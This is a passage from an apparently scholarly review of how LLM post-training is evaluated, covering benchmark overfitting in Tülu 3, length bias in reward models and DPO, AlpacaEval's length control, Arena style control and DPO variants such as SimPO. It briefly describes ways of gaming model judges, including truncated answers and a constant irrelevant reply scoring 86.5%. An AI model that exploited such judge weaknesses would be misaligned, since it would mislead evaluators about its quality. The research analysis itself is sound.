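They found a clearer case of overfitting in instruction following. IFEval checks 25 kinds of constraint that a program can verify. For IFEval-OOD, the team wrote 52 new ones, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The final 8-billion-parameter model satisfied 82.4% of the IFEval prompts but only 24.3% of the new ones. The new constraints may just be harder, since Meta's chat version of Llama showed a similar gap. An experiment with the training data gives stronger evidence of overfitting. When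 the team left out one group of synthetic examples, the SFT model's IFEval score fell 19 points, from 72.8% to 53.6%, while its score on the new constraints barely changed, going from 17.6% to 18.0%.

Tülu 3 did much better than Meta's chat models on AlpacaEval 2 with length control, which the team kept as a development test. But Meta's models did better on HREF, a win-rate test the team built for the unseen suite, with 11 categories of instruction and human-written reference answers.

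| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (development) | HREF (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.2% | 38.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 49.8% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 33.4% | 45.6% |

Tülu 3's lead of 10 or 16 points on AlpacaEval disappeared on HREF. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the two tests contain different mixtures of instructions. HREF could also favour answers written in the style of Meta's models, because it mostly uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the judge and a larger Llama model as the baseline. But the averages over all tests also reversed, with Tülu 3 ahead of Meta's models on the development suite and behind them on the unseen one. Lambert and colleagues caution that nobody outside Meta knows whether Meta used some of the unseen tests in its own development.

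Safety was the only skill without an unseen test, so the team could not check whether its safety scores, which were well above those of Meta's models, would carry over in the same way.

### What later projects kept

Later open projects adopted parts of this design. The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a suite of 43 tasks for developing base models and a held-out set of four benchmarks to guard against overfitting. One of the four, BigBenchHard, had been a development test for Tülu 3, so it was not new to the institute. Other groups adopted the institute's evaluation software. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for every test, so that differences in prompt format or scoring are not mistaken for differences in training. Shared software makes results easier to compare but does not stop researchers from tuning for the tests.

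*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, concentrated on contamination. The team searched about 9 million training examples for text that overlapped with the benchmarks they planned to report, and removed 4,187. They then evaluated most training stages on the tests each stage was meant to improve. Removing copied questions prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still pick settings that happen to suit a test. Tülu 3's team designed its unseen suite to detect this problem.

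*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a study of models that carry out long tasks with software tools, describes a stricter separation. The researchers consulted the leaderboard of Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, when choosing a family of base models and a teacher model to imitate. After that, no outside score influenced the reward, the training settings or the choice of the final version. This is very close to the third view's description of a rough guide. But the researchers also say that Toolathlon inspired their training tasks. A benchmark can therefore influence what people work on even when they refuse to tune for its score, and unseen tests do not prevent this.

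Tests introduced to fix the problems of earlier ones also become less useful over time. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints, and introduced IFBench, a test with new ones. According to *LIFT* (2026), IFBench came with training data for the same kind of task. By September 2026, Chang and colleagues had a training stage devoted to instruction following, which raised their model's IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%. Much of that gain may be real skill, but developers who watch the score as they work need a separate test to find out, because they are now using IFBench as a development test.

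The delay in fixing IFEval matters as much as the fix. IFEval dates from 2023 and IFBench from July 2025, and the contest over preference scores lasted roughly as long, about two years. In that time, a doctoral student could have started and finished several papers based on IFEval.

### Whether cheap tools would have been enough

Academics might still have taken up preference training in large numbers if nobody had published a ranking of chat models, because they could afford it.

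*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Academics led most of this work. The median paper used four GPUs, the most common models were Meta's Llama family, and 36.1% of the papers dealt with post-training, compared with 13.3% on pre-training. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used, so the median is uncertain, and the 36.1% covers all kinds of fine-tuning as well as preference alignment. Still, a limited budget would produce this pattern, and a group with four GPUs could easily have followed Zephyr's recipe.

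However, the largest category, at 48.7% of papers, studied models in use, which is also often cheap. A small budget rules out training a large model from scratch but leaves a wide choice of research questions, so it cannot by itself explain why so many groups chose to modify DPO's loss function.

Ready-made software further narrows researchers' choice of projects. One interviewee told Gururaja and colleagues that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". According to the interviews, shared tools make projects that fit them easier and other projects harder by comparison. Interviewees also described NLP research as moving in waves. After an important paper, many researchers quickly apply the new method wherever that is easy, and when the easy results run out, they study its flaws, its costs and how it works. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the main NLP archive cited BERT, an earlier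 Google language model that many groups adapted to their own tasks.

The DPO variants fit this account well, since they followed an important paper and the release of free training code. But papers in earlier waves also competed on benchmarks, so BERT's popularity doesn't show what researchers would have done without them.

Automatic scores such as AlpacaEval's are among the cheap tools that may have steered researchers more than leaderboards did. Without AlpacaEval, many papers on loss functions would have been slow and expensive to write. The cheap-tools explanation is therefore most plausible as a claim about what researchers would have done with the model judge but without the public ranking or reviewers' expectation of a better score. The two explanations make different predictions about that case.

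| Situation | If demand for higher scores chose the topics | If low cost chose the topics |
|---|---|---|
| A problem is as cheap to study as a new loss function, but no popular score covers it | Few papers | About as many papers |
| New code or a new small model appears, with no new score | Little change | A wave of papers |
| A leaderboard changes its scoring, while the tools stay the same | Authors change their methods to suit | Little change |
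| Two papers are equally sound, but only one improves a familiar score | Reviewers prefer the one with the gain | Reviewers treat them alike |

A dataset like UltraFeedback lowers the cost of research and also gives people something to compete on. The history of 2023 can't separate these two effects, because the data, the code, the small models and the scores all arrived within a few months. A doctoral student interviewed by Hardy and colleagues said that a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem, but either effect could explain that.

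A better test would compare problems that cost the same to study. With the Zephyr recipe and the same GPUs, a group could have studied harmlessness using Anthropic's free dialogues, or investigated why DPO lowers the probability of good answers. If papers on such problems turned out to be rare compared with papers on new loss functions, cost would not fully explain what researchers chose to study. The demand for scores might explain the rest, but so might the appeal of a publishable derivation.

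A researcher could directly test the last prediction in the table using peer reviews, which the conference ICLR makes public. Hao and colleagues had already gathered 613 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers to compare with accepted ones. The researcher could count how often reviewers of preference-training papers asked for a higher win rate, and check whether a gain of two or three points improved a paper's chances of acceptance after accounting for the reviewers' other complaints.

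For now, low cost is the better explanation for why academics took up preference training on small models. Judging by the interviews, reviewers' expectations are a likely reason so many of the resulting papers centred on a win rate. The closest thing to a natural experiment on this second point is AlpacaEval's switch to length-controlled win rates in 2024, which changed the score while the training code, the preference data and most of the base models stayed the same.

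## Whether win rates rose because answers were better or longer

AlpacaEval switched to length-controlled win rates in April 2024 because a model could raise its raw win rate by writing more. Some of the gains of 2023 and 2024 may therefore have come from longer answers that were no better. Labellers who tend to choose longer answers can introduce a length bias into the preference data. The training loss can exaggerate that bias, and a judge with the same bias can then give the finished model's longer answers higher scores.

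### Length in the preference data

Labellers favour longer answers, but only slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical forums decided which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a model wrote the better answer under instructions to be helpful and the worse one under instructions to be unhelpful. Always picking the longer answer would match the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

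The reward models trained on this data favored longer answers much more strongly. Singhal and colleagues gave each reward model eight answers to the same prompt and measured how closely its scores followed length. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean the score rose exactly in step with length. Yet the WebGPT reward model predicted the human choice only 61.5% of the time.

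To find out why, the team tracked how confident each reward model was about each pair during training. For most pairs, the models never learned to tell the two answers apart. In the pairs they did learn, the longer answer had usually won, and their confident mistakes overwhelmingly favored the longer answer. Length seems to be the easiest pattern for the models to learn from noisy labels.

One remedy is to remove pairs until short and long answers win equally often. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. The remedy worked on Stack, where a model trained with the balanced data wrote shorter answers than the SFT model it started from. Model judges preferred its answers to those of the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time. Balancing seems to help only if the data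 contains some other sign of quality that a reward model can learn.

### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues then ran RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with each dataset. To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, they grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. A gain within a group cannot come from a general shift towards longer answers.

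| Dataset | Average length, before and after (tokens) | Total reward gain | Gain at similar length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT figure is the least certain, because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a larger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share rose to 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit.

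These are gains in the reward model's score, and a reward model with a length bias would probably produce this pattern. The team therefore also tested the models with AlpacaFarm's simulated judges. They trained some models with a formula in place of the reward model. The formula ignored the answer's content and gave the highest reward to answers of a set length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. On WebGPT, the judges preferred the model trained this way to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The length-only model was preferred 59% of the time on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF.

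Another result in the same experiment suggests that the judgments didn't depend on length alone. The team sampled eight answers to each WebGPT prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length alone won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding would take the model far from the SFT model, so training may have lengthened the answers by making them more descriptive. Training for length can apparently change answers in other ways that raise win rates. No people judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would have liked them too.

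### Why DPO lengthens answers

DPO can have the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogues, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

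The form of the loss helps explain how a difference of 3 or 4 tokens can have such an effect. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. Suppose training makes the model slightly less likely to stop after each token, which raises the log-probability of every other token by 0.01. The log-probability of a 300-token answer then rises by 3, and that of a 200-token answer by 2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin in DPO's loss moves by 0.1 towards the longer answer. This lowers the loss if the longer answer was chosen and raises it if it was rejected. When chosen answers are longer on average, making the model less likely to stop lowers the total loss.

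*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a formal proof that DPO's loss is sensitive to length. Models trained with a corrected loss performed better and wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter. SimPO, a DPO variant, averages the log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them up.

Park and colleagues also found a parallel with the over-optimised reward models of RLHF. DPO's implicit reward, which is its log ratio multiplied by $\beta$, had little or no relation to length among the answers in the dataset. Among the trained model's own answers, which were much longer, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. A small bonus per token would produce this pattern, because it makes little difference between answers of 76 and 80 tokens but adds up over hundreds.

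Their remedy, R-DPO, subtracts a length penalty of $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeats DPO's derivation. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)\right]$$

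Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The length terms add 1, so at the start of training the modelled preference is $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and the pair gets a weight of 0.27 instead of DPO's usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73, so the model learns more from answers that won despite being shorter.

GPT-4 compared 256 of each model's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. Among models that wrote equally long answers, R-DPO improved the win rate by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. These large gains were over DPO models that a high $\beta$ had kept close to the SFT model, both in answer length and in other ways. When length was not matched, R-DPO's answers were much shorter than DPO's, and the win rates were not statistically significantly different. So most of DPO's extra length was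 unnecessary, even though GPT-4 is known to rate long answers higher.

Park and colleagues think length also explains why DPO seems to finish learning early. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. R-DPO improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long.

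The favorable tests of length penalties used only one small model, and the penalties have worked less well elsewhere. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tried two of them, R-DPO and a simpler one, in iterative DPO, where the model writes new answers for each round of training. Neither shortened the answers much, although the comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival method.

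### Removing length from the score

AlpacaEval's developers knew about length bias from the start but left it uncorrected because the people in their data had a similar bias. Once the test became a public leaderboard, competitors could exploit the bias. Dubois and colleagues showed that adding one sentence to the prompt could greatly change a model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise.

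To estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

As before, $m$ is the model under test, $b$ is the baseline, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers to instruction $x$. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The next term is the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1, an answer that is already far longer than the baseline's gains almost nothing from further length. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the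 instruction, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ accounts for the model doing relatively better or worse on difficult instructions.

The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term and averages the rest over all 805 instructions:

$$\text{win rate}^{LC}(m,b) = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose the model's fitted chance of winning on an instruction is 50%, which is 0 on the log-odds scale used inside $\sigma$. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.8, the length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1)$, or about 0.6, so the other terms must add up to −0.6. Without the length term, the chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.6) = 1/(1+e^{0.6})$, or about 35%. If every instruction were like this one, removing the length term would lower the model's win rate from 50% to 35%.

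The correction can also raise a score. Most models wrote shorter answers than the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 2,049 characters, so they gained from the correction. GPT-4, at 1,365 characters, rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. Snorkel's DPO-trained version of Mistral, one of the highest-ranked open models, averaged 2,616 characters and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, which moved it from 11 points ahead of GPT-4 to 8 points behind. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that lost the most places were open ones trained on preferences, as would be expected if their developers had exploited the length bias, deliberately or not.

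After length control, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, a change that just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). The increase is a little surprising because Arena voters also like long answers, so controlling for length could have made the two rankings less alike. The most likely explanation is that length affected AlpacaEval's ranking more than the Arena's, either because GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers more than voters did or because developers had tuned their models for AlpacaEval.

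Some researchers were working on length before AlpacaEval's official score corrected for it. Park and colleagues published R-DPO in March 2024, a month before the paper on length control, and users had already proposed their own corrections for AlpacaEval. The switch to the new score is therefore not a clean test of whether researchers follow scores.

### Where the correction fails

Length control reduced the effect of prompting without eliminating it. Under the concise and detailed prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and an older GPT-4's from 21.6% to 33.8%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one version of Llama 3 8B scored from 23% to 29% depending only on the length it was told to aim for, a difference larger than the improvements reported in many papers on training methods.

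*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises a more basic objection. To estimate the effect of length, the regression needs both short and long answers from the same model, but some models never write short ones. If all of a model's answers are far longer than the baseline's, the $\tanh$ term is close to 1 for every instruction. A general advantage of 0.2 with a length effect of 0.6 then predicts the same verdicts as an advantage of 0.8 with no length effect. The length-controlled win rate is 55% in the first case and 69% in the second, and the data can't show which is correct.

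AlpacaEval's developers added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which probably settles such cases in favour of the more verbose model. They meant it to stop a different trick, in which a model developer cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaves only the best ones intact, so that the regression attributes every loss to shortness. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. The penalty reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

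The paper that raised the objection describes a possible example. After supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, Llama 3 8B wrote about 1,900 more characters per answer, and its length-controlled win rate looked too high compared with its score on a test with known answers. The paper suggests asking such models for both shorter and longer answers, so that the regression has different lengths to compare.

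Length is only one way to influence a judge. According to *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), giving the same irrelevant reply to every instruction achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

### Length as information

Longer answers often contain more, so removing the effect of length may also remove some real quality. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divided an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of content, which they estimated with conditional entropy, a measure on which repeated text adds nothing. They wrote the relation as

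$$Q(z\mid x) \propto D(z\mid x) + H(z\mid x)$$

where $Q$ is the quality of answer $z$ to instruction $x$ as a judge perceives it, $D$ is desirability and $H$ is information mass. $D$ is a probability and $H$ an entropy, so the sum is best understood as a claim that both matter.

To test this, they altered GPT-4's answers and had GPT-4 compare them with its ordinary ones. Tripling an answer's length by repeating it lowered the win rate below 50%. Answers filled with unrelated details also lost badly. When the team asked for more detail without such defects, the win rate rose. GPT-4 evidently favored longer answers mainly when they contained more content. This agrees with the earlier test, in which a padded list misled it only 9% of the time.

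Hu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer. It raised GPT-4's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2%. They also collected human votes on both the ordinary comparison and AdapAlpaca, their own version of the test. AdapAlpaca has baseline answers in five length ranges, up to 1,000 words, and compares each answer with the baseline in the same range.

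| GPT-4's instructions | Raw win rate | Human votes | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Human and GPT-4 votes favored detailed answers about equally. The gap between the detailed and concise prompts was 51 points in the human votes and 50 in GPT-4's.

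The length-controlled win rate estimates the result when answers are equally long. It was never meant to predict ordinary human votes, though Hu and colleagues criticise it for being far from them. The last column is the fairer comparison, and against it the errors are about 6, 2 and 10 points instead of 24, 7 and 17. The largest error suggests that length control also removed some of the effect of real quality. AdapAlpaca may exaggerate this, because GPT-4 had to write the baseline answers to a set word count, which could have made them worse.

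The same test gives the best estimate here of how much of DPO's improvement came from length. The team compared Tülu 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI before and after DPO, which lengthened their answers by about 40%.

| Model size | DPO's gain on AlpacaEval | DPO's gain at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

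In percentage points, 68% to 84% of the gain remained. This somewhat overstates how much remained, because the models started with higher win rates on AdapAlpaca, and a point is easier to gain at 11% than at 7%. On the log-odds scale, 53% of the gain remained for the smallest model, 56% for the middle one and 67% for the largest. The length ranges are also 200 words wide, so a longer answer could keep some advantage within its range. A reasonable estimate is that roughly half to two-thirds of the gain from DPO in these models, as judged by GPT-4, came from something other than length.

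### Headings, bold text and tone

Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction for its human votes in August 2024. The announcement, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), opened with the question of why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens matter much more in a short answer than in a long one. The formula becomes

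$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^{\top} Z\big)$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are now the two models' strengths, $Z$ is the list of differences in style and $\gamma$ the effect of each. Length had by far the largest effect, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An advantage of one unit in length, on the scale LMSYS used, turns an even contest into a 56% chance of winning and is worth about 43 Arena points.

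When the rankings were adjusted for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The first three places hardly changed. On the site's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd place into a tie for 1st.

The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. LMSYS also warned that its analysis was observational. For example, explaining the reasoning step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so correcting for length also removes some of the benefit of being right.

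Model judges appear to give style even more weight. Feuer and colleagues, in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had judges using Arena-Hard's method give each answer an overall verdict and separate marks for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over four judges, a model's style score had a correlation of 0.999 with its overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations alone don't prove that style determined the verdict, because a judge's overall preference for an answer may raise its marks on every criterion.

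Their second experiment is more convincing because they altered the answers directly. Changing one important fact in each of their highest-scoring model's answers lowered its score by 13%. Having GPT-4o-mini compress the answers as far as it could, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered the score by 63%, and a sarcastic rewrite lowered it by 96%. The judge penalised brevity almost five times as much as a significant error, so its scores are a poor guide to whether a model is honest.

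Feuer and colleagues also measured how DPO on UltraFeedback affected three Llama 3 8B models that had been trained with SFT on different datasets. The table shows the change in points.

| SFT data | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

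The judge's score rose in every case, but scores on the tests with known answers rose only slightly or fell, except for safety in the Magpie model. The changes in following instructions are all within the margin of error. These results don't support papers that cited a higher judge score as evidence of more accurate answers. Few would expect preference training to teach a model new facts, though, and it may have improved the conversation in ways these tests don't measure.

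Arena made style control the default view of its leaderboard in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same correction for its own votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds, after newer models became more emotionally expressive. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena backed by the French government. The effects of formatting, length and language overlapped considerably there too. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning. Each new correction removes another feature that developers could exploit, though readers may value that feature.

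### Bias or preference

Length still affects how some newer models score answers, but they don't always favour the longer one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers padded with filler and answers with part of the content cut off. Claude marked the padded answers down and preferred the complete answer to the cut one 96% of the time. Some reward models now favour concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), which used school maths problems, an older reward model recognised the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the wordy one and 50% when it was the concise one. For a newer model from the Allen Institute, the figures were 56% and 81%.

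But in *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue, model judges still favoured longer answers more strongly than people did (17.3% against 12.9%). *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) also lists text length among the largest differences between model judges and Arena voters.

People's own liking for detail is mostly genuine. Hu and colleagues' voters chose detailed answers over ordinary ones 62% of the time and concise ones only 11%, probably because they found the extra detail useful. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the effect of style as difficult to separate from what users actually want. Training that treats all length as a fault can therefore do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which two methods of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

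People can genuinely prefer answers that are worse. In comparisons of medical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were longer and tended to do worse on the criteria that mattered for patient safety. Readers who can't check a diagnosis may take thoroughness as a sign of competence.

Models can easily add detail, and that matters more for comparing training methods than whether users like it. Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for more detail raised GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 14 points, more than DPO added to any of the Tülu 2 models. Longer answers after training are therefore weak evidence of a better method, even if every user welcomes them, and researchers were right to correct for length when comparing methods. The improvement that remained in the Tülu 2 models at similar length is better evidence that DPO taught them something. If a paper reported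 only a raw win rate and not answer length, readers cannot tell how much of the gain would have come from simply asking the model for more detail.

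## Whether new training methods beat the original

Length control removes one unfair advantage that a new training method can have over an old one, but not the advantage of better tuning. Researchers who invent a DPO variant usually choose its settings carefully, and if they tune DPO less carefully, the variant can win without being a better method. Only a few studies have tuned or tested many methods in the same way, and their results are less favorable to the variants than those in the papers that introduced them.

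### What the variants change

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log ratios grows. Training therefore never has a reason to stop pushing the two answers apart, even if the preference came from a single noisy label. Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO (identity preference optimization), identified this kind of overfitting, as *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. IPO sets a target for the gap and penalises the squared distance from it. For one preference pair, the loss is

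$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ sets the target. If the log ratios are +2 and −3, the gap is 5. With $\tau$ at 0.1 the target is also 5, so IPO's loss is zero and this pair has no further effect, while DPO would keep widening the gap. If the gap grew to 8, IPO's loss would be 9 and training would pull the answers back together.

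SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argued that DPO trains one quantity and the finished model then writes with another. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, but a finished model writes from its own probabilities alone. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses this average as the reward and asks the chosen answer to win by a margin $\gamma$:

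$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Suppose a chosen answer of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −160 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has −100. The rejected answer has the higher total, but the chosen one has the higher average per token, −0.8 against −1.0. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, so the modelled probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 0.35. It would reach 0.5 only if the chosen answer's average were higher by $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.5 here.

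ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also needs no reference model, and it merges SFT and preference training into one step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$. The first term is an SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the mean is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the modelled probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 0.6.

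KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) instead changes the data. Each training example is a single answer marked good or bad, so a developer could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks without collecting comparisons. KTO keeps DPO's implicit reward, pushing it above a reference point for good answers and below that point for bad ones. The reference point is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the SFT model. Training pushes less on answers whose reward is already far from the reference point. This idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Two weights let trainers count bad answers more heavily than good ones, or the reverse.

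### The gains reported for SimPO

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They followed the Zephyr recipe for the base versions, and also started from the chat versions that Mistral and Meta had released. Each chat model wrote five new answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a small reward model picked the best and the worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

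| Method | Mistral base | Mistral chat | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The standard errors on AlpacaEval were 1.0 to 1.4 points per model, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the leads there. IPO, KTO and ORPO trailed DPO in every column, so the paper with the best-known claim for a DPO variant is also evidence against most of the other variants. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) also reports that KTO and another variant, CPO, often failed to beat DPO.

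Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with SimPO, using labels from a stronger reward model. In human voting on Chatbot Arena, their model ranked 25th, the highest of any model under 10 billion parameters, while Google's original ranked 36th. This comparison did not include a copy trained with DPO.

The methods ranked differently on other tests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Llama 3 chat model got 68.7% right before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. ORPO, which had the lowest win rate of the five methods on this model, reduced the score least, to 64.6%.

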